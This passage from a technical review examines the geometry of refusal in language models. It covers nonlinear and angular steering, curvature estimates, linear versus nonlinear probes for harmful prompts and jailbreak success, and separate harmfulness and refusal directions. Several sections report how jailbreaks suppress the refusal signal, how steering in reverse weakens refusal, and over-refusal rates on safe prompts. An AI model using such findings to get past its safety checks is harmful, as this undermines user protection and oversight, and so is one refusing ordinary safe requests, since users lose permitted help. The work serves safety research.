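The last step has no exact solution, because most points in the feature space don't correspond to any activation. No activation has a first entry of 2 whose square is 9, for example. The method therefore uses an approximate return map, ψ. For artificial data, ψ is an average of the training activations, weighted towards those with similar coordinates. For the language models, it is a regression fitted to the training activations. Twenty coordinates can't preserve everything in an activation, so the method also restores what the round trip loses:

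h′ = ψ(φ(h) + αẑ) + [h − ψ(φ(h))]

If α is zero, h′ equals h. Otherwise, the size and direction of the change depend on h, whereas ordinary addition shifts every activation by the same vector. With p = 1, the method reduces to steering with linear PCA. The linear baseline in the experiments was addition along a difference-in-means direction.

### Does the advantage grow with distortion?

Raval and colleagues placed two classes of artificial data on patches of a sphere, embedded the sphere in 512 dimensions and increased its curvature by shrinking its radius. Distortion rose with curvature. Linear steering and Curveball performed similarly at low curvature, but at high curvature linear steering pushed points far from the data. In the most curved cases, Curveball's deviation was about a third as large as linear steering's.

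However, the test favours Curveball in two ways. First, the sphere's radius shrank from 100 to 0.5 before the embedding while the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so the largest linear steps became huge relative to the sphere. Second, Curveball's output is a weighted average of training points, so it stays within the region they span even if the method has found the wrong curve.

The results were mixed in the language models. The table shows the largest change each method achieved. For behaviours, this is the percentage-point rise in the probability of the matching answer, and for tones, it is the rise in a judge model's score out of 100.

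| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

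Curveball did better than the linear baseline in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Its clearest gains were on behaviours in Phi, where the baseline barely worked.

Raval and colleagues do not report testing whether the gains on these concepts grow with the distortion ratio. They show that the best linear direction varies across the activation space. When they divided the Llama activations for corrigibility into clusters and calculated a steering vector for each, the vectors differed substantially from the overall one. But the same result would occur if the activations formed separate flat clusters, and corrigibility is the only behaviour on which linear steering performed better in Llama. The study provides evidence that adapting the steering method to the activation can help with some concepts, but only weak evidence that curvature is the reason, and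 none about refusal.

### Harmful and harmless groups, layer by layer

No published study appears to have measured the curvature of harmful and harmless groups of activations at each layer. Researchers have measured simpler properties: how far apart the groups are, how widely each one spreads, and which activations are neighbours.

Raw distances are misleading here because activations tend to grow from layer to layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each layer's difference-in-means vector by the average norm at that layer.

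*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) removes the effect of activation length by taking the cosine similarity between each activation and a harmfulness direction learned for that layer. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on safety data, harmful prompts scored near zero in roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more in the late ones. Harmless prompts stayed near zero on average. Three other model families showed the same pattern. These scores show how the groups separate with depth, but they could look the same whether each group lay on a flat or a curved surface. Separation at a given layer also may not concern refusal, since the wording of prompts alone can produce it, as in *Question, Then Affirm*.

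Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* provides the most direct measurement of neighbourhoods, using replies from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Xu averaged the activations of the first eight tokens of each reply and sorted the replies into three groups: 753 answers to harmless prompts, 752 refusals of harmful prompts and 47 harmful answers. For each test reply, Xu calculated the average distance to the five nearest training replies in each group. Refusals lay closer together (an average distance of 1.33) than harmless answers did (2.90). Harmful answers were about as close to refusals (2.91) as to other harmful answers (2.98).

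Part of this pattern reflects wording and sample size more than the shape of refusal. Refusals tend to open with the same stock phrases, which would bring their activations closer together. The training set also had only 33 harmful answers, compared with 526 refusals, and nearest neighbours are farther away in a smaller sample even when the underlying region is the same.

Xu also compared the squared distance between group means with the spread within the groups:

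separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (spread of A + spread of B)

All three pairs of groups were most separate at layer 9 of 16. The separation score was 0.57 for refusals against harmless answers and 0.28 for refusals against harmful answers. Adding a difference-in-means vector from harmful answers towards refusals at that layer stopped 11 of 14 harmful answers. Nine became refusals and two became ambiguous, while all 50 harmless answers stayed intact. Linear steering therefore worked even though the harmful answers did not form a compact region, but 14 cases are too few to estimate how well it works in general.

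Some related measurements are easy to mistake for curvature. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) ranks reference prompts by their distance from a test prompt at every layer, on the hypothesis that harmless prompts stay together while jailbreaks drift. These ranks don't change when all distances grow by the same factor, but they don't measure curvature. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) detects malicious prompts using the number of dimensions their tokens occupy at each layer. This number can't distinguish flat from curved shapes, since a flat sheet and the surface of a ball both have two dimensions.

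Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CurvaLID*, do compare the "curvature" of adversarial and harmless prompts, and their detector catches about 99% of the adversarial ones. But they measure it in a separate, smaller network that they trained to tell harmless datasets apart, not in the chat model. For neighbouring words with vectors u and v at an angle θ, their formula is

θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖)

Doubling the length of both vectors doubles this value, whereas doubling the size of a curve halves its geometric curvature. The formula may help with detection, but it does not show that the chat model's activations lie on a curved surface.

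### Apparent curvature from few samples

The curvature of the two groups would be hard to estimate reliably from a finite sample. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025) calls such estimates "highly unreliable" in high dimensions because they can be severely biased, even if they become correct with unlimited data.

A straight line with a little noise shows how large the bias can be. Suppose points lie one unit apart on a line in 2,000 dimensions, about as many as Llama-3.2-1B has, and each coordinate of each point has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise is small in any one dimension, but it adds 40 to the squared distance between any two points, so points m steps apart on the line are about √(m² + 40) apart in space.

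With ten neighbours, links reach about five steps in either direction. A path between points 100 steps apart needs 20 links of about 8.06 each, or 161 in total. The straight-line distance is about 100.2, so the ratio is 1.61, higher than for a half circle, even though the line is straight. With 20 neighbours the ratio falls to 1.18. Angles are just as misleading, because a path through each successive point appears to turn by about 118 degrees at every step.

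More data would help, but the amount needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. A grid with two points along each of 16 dimensions has 65,536 points. Using about 2,000 personas, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) estimated in *PersonaManifold* that persona activations occupy 15 to 23 dimensions in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Refusal data might need fewer dimensions, but that isn't safe to assume.

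A practical control is to calculate the same ratio for random data. A researcher could draw flat Gaussian clouds with the same number of points, mean and covariance as the harmful and harmless groups. Only the amount by which the real data's ratio exceeds the random data's would count as evidence of curvature. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) takes this approach with word vectors. It notes that the comparison removes only the bias that the real and random data share, and that its ten random draws are too few to calibrate significance precisely.

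*PersonaManifold* adds two other checks. Differences in curvature between types of persona remained when the researchers compared only regions of similar density, which makes uneven sampling a less likely explanation. They also tested whether geodesic distance could predict which of two personas behaved more like a third. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time, an ordinary neighbour-graph distance 65.8%, and a version that also counted rare directions of variation as longer 68.2%. For refusal, the equivalent test would be whether geodesic distance is better than straight-line distance at predicting which prompts a model treats alike.

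### Curvature of the loss

"Curvature" has a second meaning in research on steering: how sharply a model's output responds as its activations change. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, studied this kind of curvature for steering by addition. Their loss L is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a first word typical of the intended behaviour. If one changes the steering vector v by a small amount t along a direction u, the loss becomes approximately

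L(v + tu) ≈ L(v) + t(g · u) + ½t²(uᵀHu)

Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Directions u in which uᵀHu has an especially large magnitude are "sharp", meaning that small changes along them can have large and erratic effects.

This curvature is independent of the shape of the data. Activations can lie on a flat plane while the loss changes sharply across it. In one condition, Azizi and colleagues found that the sharp directions and the directions in which activations vary most overlapped no more than two random sets of directions would.

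They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, which gives 36 conditions. For each task they built a difference-in-means vector from 20 contrasting pairs and estimated the sharp directions from 12 other prompts. The largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest they found, but this ratio is unstable. In one check on refusal, it rose from 766 to 1,488 as the algorithm ran longer. The sharp directions are less affected.

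Sharp directions accounted for only about 1 to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. Steering with that part alone favoured the wrong first word on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition, and on all inputs for refusal in Llama. Azizi and colleagues therefore call these directions adversarial. But random directions also favoured the wrong word on 60 to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so only the highest rates are clearly worse than those of random directions. For refusal, the target word was "I", which can begin "I can't help" or "I'd be happy to".

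The results for complete replies are more informative. Azizi and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal of harmful requests with the original vector and with a corrected one, from which they had removed the sharp part. They used 50 replies per condition. Qwen refused 78% of requests without steering, 36 to 44% with the original vector and 88 to 98% with the corrected one. For Llama the figures were, in the same order, 62%, 24 to 52% and 74 to 76%. In Mistral, a count based mainly on stock phrases missed many refusals. The rates measured with a judge model were 52% without steering, 68% with the original vector and 88% with the corrected one.

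Surprisingly, the original vector weakened refusal in two models, even though Arditi and colleagues had strengthened refusal with a difference-in-means direction. When Azizi and colleagues tested that direction, it produced 100% refusal without any correction. It was almost perpendicular to their own vector in Qwen, and its sharp part was about half as large. In the same comparison, their uncorrected vector produced 92% refusal in Qwen, compared with 44% at the same layer in the main experiment. The correction can rescue a poor vector, but the failure it repairs depends heavily on how researchers build and apply the vector.

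Azizi and colleagues also applied the vectors in reverse, to weaken refusal. With the sharp part alone, Llama refused every request. The corrected vector weakened refusal more than the original did, raising the share of replies that were not refusals from 68% to 80% in Qwen and from 33% to 40% in Llama. They conclude that sharp directions act as noise that disrupts steering both toward and away from refusal.

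The correction also reduced over-refusal in Qwen. On 100 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, Qwen wrongly refused 4% without steering, 16% with the original vector and 11% with the corrected one. In Llama the rate stayed at 11 to 12% throughout, although the corrected vector turned most complete refusals into partial answers. Steering with the sharp part alone made both models refuse at least 95% of these safe prompts. These tests used weaker steering than the main refusal experiment, so they don't measure over-refusal at the strength that produced the largest safety gains.

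## Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and test on new ones. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes tests whether a flat boundary separates two groups of activations as well as a curved one. This is a narrower question than how curved the activations are, and it avoids some of the difficulty of measuring curvature. If a nonlinear probe scores clearly higher than a linear one, the best boundary is probably not flat. Probe scores alone don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

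### Linear, MLP and polynomial probes

A linear probe calculates a score from an activation h:

s = b + w · h

Training sets the weights w and the number b, and the probe predicts "harmful" if the score is positive.

An MLP probe calculates several weighted sums of the activation, replaces each negative sum with zero, and adds up the results with further weights:

s = b + v · max(0, Wh)

Replacing negative sums with zero is what lets the boundary bend. A polynomial probe bends it differently, by adding products of the activation's entries to the linear formula:

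s = b + Σ w_i h_i + Σ w_ij h_i h_j + Σ w_ijk h_i h_j h_k + …

Suppose the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to group A, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) belong to group B. No straight line separates the groups, and the best one classifies three of the four points correctly. The polynomial score h₁h₂ is 1 for both points in A and −1 for both in B. An MLP probe can also separate them with four weighted sums:

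s = max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂) − max(0, h₁ − h₂) − max(0, h₂ − h₁)

This score is 2 for group A and −2 for group B.

Polynomial probes can become very large. For Llama-3.2-3B, whose activations have 3,072 entries, a linear probe has 3,073 learned numbers, but a full table of weights for pairs of entries has over 9 million. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, reduced this to about 197,000 by building each term from 64 learned directions u_r:

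Σ λ_r (u_r · h)^k

With k = 2, the term adds up the squared components along these directions, so it can respond to both large positive and large negative components, which a linear probe can't do.

### Why a higher score does not show use

A nonlinear probe can compute something that the model never computes. In the four-point example, h₁ might encode whether a prompt is in English and h₂ whether it is a question. The polynomial probe detects whether the two answers match, but the probe does the multiplication, and the model might use each property separately without ever combining them. A large enough probe could even perform computations that the model's later layers would normally perform.

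Flexible probes can also fit chance patterns in the training data, and in high dimensions even a linear probe is flexible. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can correctly divide almost any set of d + 1 points, however they are labeled. A linear probe could perfectly separate 3,000 activations with 3,072 entries each even if the labels were random. Accuracy on new data is a better test than accuracy on the training data, especially when compared with the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Oldfield and colleagues also point to earlier proposals to judge a probe's accuracy relative to its complexity.

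Even a simple probe that is highly accurate on new data may detect a feature that has little effect on the reply. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied 385 harmful prompts and 385 closely matched harmless ones in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much training data they have. With ordinary translations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with about 8% of harmful prompts in the top tier on average, but with over 70% in the lower two. In the third tier, linear probes trained separately for each language still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.

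Ifebi and colleagues suggest that these harmful prompts have too small a component along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. They count a reply as compliance whenever a classifier does not label it a refusal, so they may overstate how many replies were harmful. But the main result does not depend on the exact rates. The model often failed to refuse even though its activations contained information about harmfulness.

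### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Most probing studies of refusal compare harmful with harmless prompts. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, instead trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They presented 300 harmful requests in their original form and in versions made with 35 attack methods, which gave 10,800 prompts. They ran these on five models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and used another model to judge whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request. Most attempts failed (the median success rate across methods ranged from 2% in Llama-3.2-3B to 26% in Ministral-8B), so the researchers trained their probes on subsets in which half the attempts had succeeded.

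Kirch and colleagues compared a linear probe, an MLP probe with eight hidden units, and a small transformer. They trained probes on the activation of the last prompt token, taken either from a single layer or averaged over all layers. The single-layer probes were slightly more accurate at deeper layers. The table shows the test accuracy of the probes trained on the average.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Transformer |
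|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 77% | 75% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 81% | 81% |
| Ministral-8B | 89% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 81% | 79% |

The MLP probe did not beat the linear probe in any model, and the transformer probe beat it only in Llama-3.1, by about one percentage point. The test sets contained between 197 and 1,138 prompts, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

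These accuracies provide no evidence of a curved boundary, but they don't rule one out. The test sets made up a fifth of the data, which implies that four of the five models had fewer training prompts than entries in an activation. With so few prompts, a flat boundary could fit the training data perfectly whatever the shape of the true boundary, and a nonlinear probe would have had too few examples to learn a complicated boundary reliably.

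When Kirch and colleagues trained probes on one layer and tested them on another, MLP probes were on average 0.1 to 2.9 points more accurate than linear probes, depending on the model. In Ministral, the share of layer pairs with accuracy above 80% was 17% for linear probes and 33% for MLP probes. Kirch and colleagues conclude that MLP probes capture more complex features. Most of the gains in average accuracy are small, though, and a probe that transfers well between layers may simply be less sensitive to changes in the scale or position of the activations.

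The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful attack methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Mean accuracy ranged across models from 41% to 79% for linear probes and from 48% to 76% for the two nonlinear types. Ministral was the only model in which any probe type averaged above 64%. Linear probes did better than both nonlinear types in three models and worse than both in two.

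From this, Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit distinct, nonlinear features of prompts. The results are better evidence that the features are distinct than that they are nonlinear. A probe trained on nine attacks could fail on the tenth even if each attack changed the activations along its own straight direction. If all attacks shared a curved boundary, nonlinear probes should transfer better than linear ones, but they didn't do so consistently.

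The probes may also have learned to recognize attack methods without learning why they work. Suppose one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both appear equally often. A probe that only identifies the method can predict success with 90% accuracy, but it has no basis for predicting the success of a method absent from its training data. Success rates in the study varied between methods from near zero to over 90% in Ministral. Predicting success from the method's name alone would be a useful baseline.

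Accuracy is also hard to compare across the missing attacks because they succeed at different rates. A probe that always predicts failure is 95% accurate on an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, but only 10% accurate on one that succeeds 90% of the time. A mean accuracy below 50% can therefore reflect a badly placed threshold. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, would show whether a probe still ranks successful attempts above failed ones.

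In a causal test, editing activations using nonlinear probes shifted harmful compliance more than editing them using linear probes, whether the aim was to strengthen refusal or weaken it. This is stronger evidence that nonlinear features matter than the probes' accuracies are.

### Detecting harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues used a far larger dataset, WildGuardMix, which has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. Many were written to evade safety measures, and each is labeled harmful or harmless. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of a prompt and trained probes on four models.

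The table shows F1 scores on the test prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags). The polynomial probe includes products of up to five entries.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
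| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe scored highest of the three in every model, but its advantage over the linear probe was only 0.04 to 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, the sampling error of an accuracy near 87% is about 0.8 points. Testing both probes on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but the advantage in Qwen3 is still negligible. For particular categories of harm, the gain reached 10% in some models.

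The type of probe mattered much less than the difference between datasets. On validation prompts drawn from the training collection, linear probes had F1 scores of 95 to 98, but they scored 10 to 12 points lower on the separate test set. Polynomial probes lost about as much. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes generalized poorly from short to long inputs, and designed new types to handle this change. Linear probes remain attractive because, according to Anthropic, they detect jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model and add almost no computation.

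Oldfield and colleagues designed their probe to use its nonlinear part only when necessary. They trained the linear part first, froze it, then trained the terms that multiply pairs of entries, and so on. In use, the probe calculates the linear score and stops if that score implies a confident answer. Otherwise, it adds the next term. With suitable settings, the probe performed about as well this way as the full polynomial did, while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. Most prompts evidently didn't need the higher terms, so any benefit from a curved boundary came mainly from a minority of ambiguous prompts.

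The polynomial terms also don't reveal a simple curved feature. For one plainly harmful prompt in Gemma, the linear and pairwise terms gave a total score of 18.11, but the pairs of entries that raised it most contributed only about 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations are dense and hard to interpret.

Two of the four models were base models, which have had no chat training. Probes detected harmful prompts in them almost as well as in the other two. A model can therefore encode harmfulness without having learned to refuse, so even a very accurate probe trained on harmfulness labels may reveal little about refusal.

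### Steering with a nonlinear classifier

One way to find out whether a nonlinear probe reads something the model uses is to steer with it. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, did this for tone and debating style, though not for refusal. Their method, K-Steering, trains one MLP classifier to distinguish all the styles in a dataset. It then changes an activation in the direction that most improves the classifier's scores:

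h′ = h − α ∇L(h)

The loss L is the mean score of the styles to avoid minus the mean score of the target styles, and ∇L is its gradient. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so this formula reduces to ordinary addition. For an MLP classifier, the gradient depends on h.

In the four-point example, the score h₁h₂ rises fastest in the direction (h₂, h₁). This direction is (−1, 2) at the point (2, −1), and (2, −1) at the point (−1, 2). Each step takes its activation to (1, 1), but the two steps point in different directions, whereas addition would move both activations in the same direction.

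Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using six tones and ten debating styles. Their linear baseline added a difference-in-means vector. For both methods, they searched for the highest steering strength at which a judge model still rated the text as coherent. They trained another classifier on the final layer to measure how much steering raised the probability of the target styles.

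K-Steering had a larger effect than the linear baseline in 14 of 15 comparisons. In Mistral-7B, it raised the probability of a single tone by 0.46, compared with 0.24 for addition. The exception was steering Mistral towards two tones at once, where addition did slightly better. The classifier that measured success could favour K-Steering, because it had the same architecture and training procedure as the one that guided K-Steering, although the researchers trained it on separate data. A judge model also rated the replies for the combinations where the classifier had found the largest differences. K-Steering scored higher in 10 of 15 of these comparisons, in some by only 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

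The advantage also depended on how the steering was applied. When applied to all layers at once, K-Steering did better on two of six pairs of debating styles, worse on two and equally well on two. A variant for removing a style did better than linear ablation for six of the ten debating styles but for none of the six tones.

A single step of K-Steering moves each activation in a straight line. With several smaller steps, the path can bend because the method recalculates the gradient at each step. On the same six pairs, the smaller steps scored 0.57 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 to 0.81 for single steps. If following a curve were essential, we would expect the smaller steps to score clearly higher. K-Steering's advantage at a single layer might come from choosing a different direction for each activation, or from training one classifier on all the styles together. Replacing the MLP with a linear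 classifier trained on the same labels would help distinguish these explanations.

### Two properties under one label

A nonlinear probe can also do better because its label combines several properties, such as harmfulness and refusal, that are each linear. Zhao and colleagues examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds. They checked whether prompts the model had handled wrongly were closer to refused harmful prompts or to accepted harmless ones.

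Whether the activations grouped by harmfulness or by refusal depended on the token. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model accepted lay closer to harmful prompts that it refused, so the activations grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the whole prompt, the same accepted prompts lay closer to accepted harmless prompts, so the activations grouped by refusal. Harmless prompts that the model refused followed the same grouping at each token. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

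Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

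The opposite effects are good evidence that the two directions differ. They are weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's assessment of harm, because that direction may simply promote refusal words, including "No".

Suppose, then, that the four-point example describes these two properties. The first entry is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 if the model refuses and −1 if it answers:

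| Prompt | Activation | Did the model respond as intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Harmless, answered | (−1, −1) | Yes |
| Harmful, answered | (1, −1) | No |
| Harmless, refused | (−1, 1) | No |

A linear probe can perfectly recover harmfulness from the first entry and refusal from the second. But if researchers label each prompt only by whether the model responded as intended, the best linear probe misclassifies one of the four cases, while a nonlinear probe classifies them all correctly. The researchers might conclude that "safety" has a nonlinear representation. Labeling harmfulness and refusal separately would reveal two linear directions, much as the labels "my disc" and "your disc" did for the Othello model.

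The label used by Kirch and colleagues may have a similar problem. Their judge model counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply fulfilled the request, and excluded vague or incoherent replies. So an attempt could fail because the model refused or because it didn't understand a disguised request. Suppose one entry measures understanding, the other measures willingness to answer, and an attempt succeeds only if both are positive. Then (5, −1) and (−1, 5) are failures, but their midpoint, (2, 2), is a success. No flat boundary can put two points on one side and their midpoint on the other, even though each property is linear.

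"Harmful" may cover several properties. The forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that directions for different kinds of harm don't converge to a single direction. It also warns that a high AUC on familiar data can come from superficial wording. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

The property a probe is trained to detect affects how researchers explain jailbreaks. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on safe and harmful prompts. They found that jailbreaks move activations towards the safe group, and concluded that jailbreaks distort the model's perception of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the activations still indicate harmfulness. The two accounts may be compatible, because harmfulness and refusal usually coincide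 in such training prompts. If the probes learned refusal, they would classify a harmful prompt as safe when a jailbreak suppressed only refusal.

Zhao and colleagues used this distinction to build a detector that classifies prompts by the harmfulness signal instead of the refusal signal. In Qwen2, its accuracy at identifying persuasion-based jailbreaks was 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and describes a training method that links them so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusal. The method improved safety without reducing the models' general capabilities.

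## The mathematics of steering by rotation

Addition and ablation change both the direction and the length of an activation, whereas rotation changes only its direction. The methods are still closely related, because for any single activation, some rotation produces the same change in direction as addition or ablation. But they also differ in how they act on a group of activations at once. This difference and the difference in length determine what a successful rotation experiment can show about the shape of refusal.

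### Addition and ablation as rotations

Vu and Nguyen derive the connection by splitting an activation h into its component along the refusal direction r̂ and a part h⊥ at right angles to it:

h = (r̂ · h) r̂ + h⊥

Let u be h⊥ scaled to length 1, and let θ₀ be the angle between h and r̂, which lies between 0 and 180 degrees. The activation is then

h = ‖h‖ (cos θ₀ r̂ + sin θ₀ u)

Addition changes only the component along r̂:

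h + α r̂ = (r̂ · h + α) r̂ + ‖h⊥‖ u

The result still lies in the plane that contains h and r̂. If one rescales it to the original length, only the angle has changed, so the two steps together amount to a rotation in that plane. The new angle θ satisfies

cot θ = (r̂ · h + α) / ‖h⊥‖

where cot θ is cos θ / sin θ. A large positive α brings the angle close to 0 degrees and a large negative one brings it close to 180, but neither limit is ever reached. Ablation makes the component along r̂ zero, so it always turns the activation to exactly 90 degrees. The argument fails only if h already points along r̂ or directly away from it. There is then no plane to rotate in, and ablation leaves a zero vector, which has no direction.

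For example, suppose an activation has a component of 3 along r̂, a component of 4 along a second axis, and a remainder of length 12 at right angles to both. Its norm is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, and its angle to r̂ is 76.7 degrees. Ablation removes the component along r̂, which reduces the norm to 12.65 and turns the activation by 13.3 degrees. Adding 6 along r̂ instead raises that component to 9 and the norm to 15.52, and turns the activation by 22.1 degrees.

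The same addition turns other activations by different angles. If the first component is −3 instead of 3, adding 6 turns the activation by 26.7 degrees. Addition with rescaling therefore rotates each activation differently, in a different plane, so no single rotation could replace it for a whole group of activations.

How much the rescaling matters depends on where the steering happens. In the residual stream, rescaling is unnecessary for the next block because RMSNorm removes the change in length from the block's input, but the stream itself keeps the change. Vu and Nguyen therefore describe addition and ablation in real models as approximate rotations. In their own experiments, they steer after normalization, so any change in length would reach the block.

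The equation for θ also works in reverse. To bring an activation to a chosen angle θ by addition, one needs

α = ‖h⊥‖ (cot θ − cot θ₀)

which differs from token to token. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, point out that addition with this α, followed by rescaling, gives exactly the same result as rotating the activation towards r̂. They use this fact to compare methods that produce the same angle but different lengths.

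### The steering plane

Rotating in a plane that contains the activation itself has the disadvantage of also changing everything in the activation unrelated to refusal, because all of it lies partly in that plane. In the example, adding 6 and rescaling to norm 13 shrinks the remainder from 12 to 10.05.

Vu and Nguyen avoid this with a method they call Angular Steering, which uses one fixed steering plane for all activations and all layers. They construct it as follows:

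1. Compute a difference-in-means direction at two places in every layer, before the attention block and before the MLP block.
2. Choose the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to the others and scale it to length 1. This is the first axis, b₁, and it serves as the refusal direction.
3. Apply PCA to all the directions and take the first principal component, d.
4. Remove the part of d that lies along b₁ and scale the rest to length 1. This gives the second axis, b₂.

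In symbols, the last step is

b₂ = (d − (d · b₁) b₁) / ‖d − (d · b₁) b₁‖

If b₁ is (1, 0, 0) and d is (0.6, 0.8, 0), subtracting 0.6 b₁ from d leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and scaling that to unit length gives b₂ = (0, 1, 0).

The second axis, b₂, captures the main way the measured direction changes from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen assume that each layer's estimate approximates one true refusal direction shared by all layers. If the directions differ for another reason, such as a change in how strongly the prompts' wording affects the activations, b₂ could include features unrelated to refusal. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that their choice of plane is a heuristic.

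PCA also leaves the sign of d undetermined, since a principal component and its negative describe the same line. Flipping d flips b₂, so a position of 90 degrees becomes 270 degrees. Angles from two models, or from two separately constructed planes, are therefore not directly comparable.

### Offset and target-angle rotation

Let c₁ = b₁ · h and c₂ = b₂ · h be the activation's coordinates in the steering plane. The activation h is the sum of an in-plane part, p = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂, and a remainder, q = h − p, which is perpendicular to the plane. Both kinds of rotation leave q unchanged.

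Offset rotation turns every in-plane part by the same angle φ:

h′ = q + (c₁ cos φ − c₂ sin φ) b₁ + (c₁ sin φ + c₂ cos φ) b₂

As a matrix that multiplies h, this is

R = I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + [b₁ b₂] R_φ [b₁ b₂]ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and R_φ is the two-by-two rotation matrix with rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ). The first two terms together keep the remainder. The third term extracts the two coordinates, rotates them by φ and maps them back into the full space.

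Target-angle rotation turns each in-plane part until it points at one chosen angle θ:

h′ = q + ‖p‖ (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

Rotating p to angle θ always produces a vector of length ‖p‖ in the direction θ. With Vu and Nguyen's formula, one therefore computes a unit vector in that direction in advance and multiplies it by ‖p‖. This avoids measuring the activation's current angle and subtracting it from θ to find how far to rotate.

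The table shows the result of applying each operation to the activation from the earlier example and to a second activation whose component along the direction has the same size but the opposite sign. Both have a remainder of length 12 and start with norm 13.

| Operation | (3, 4) becomes | (−3, 4) becomes | New norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the first axis | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 12.65 and 12.65 |
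| Addition of 6 along the first axis | (9, 4) | (3, 4) | 15.52 and 13 |
| Offset rotation by 90 degrees | (−4, 3) | (−4, −3) | 13 and 13 |
| Target-angle rotation to 0 degrees | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 13 and 13 |

Both rotations preserve the norm, but only offset rotation preserves the distance between the two activations, which is 6 before and after. Target-angle rotation moves both to the same point in the plane, so later layers can't use this plane to recover which side of zero each one came from. It preserves only ‖p‖, the distance from the origin. Ablation also removes the information about which side each came from, but it keeps the second coordinate.

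Offset rotation has a different drawback, which is that it moves some activations towards the refusal direction and others away from it, so its effect on a prompt depends on the activation's starting angle. For example, a turn of 90 degrees takes (0, −4) to (4, 0), which points along b₁, but it takes (4, 0) to (0, 4), which is perpendicular to b₁.

### The adaptive mask

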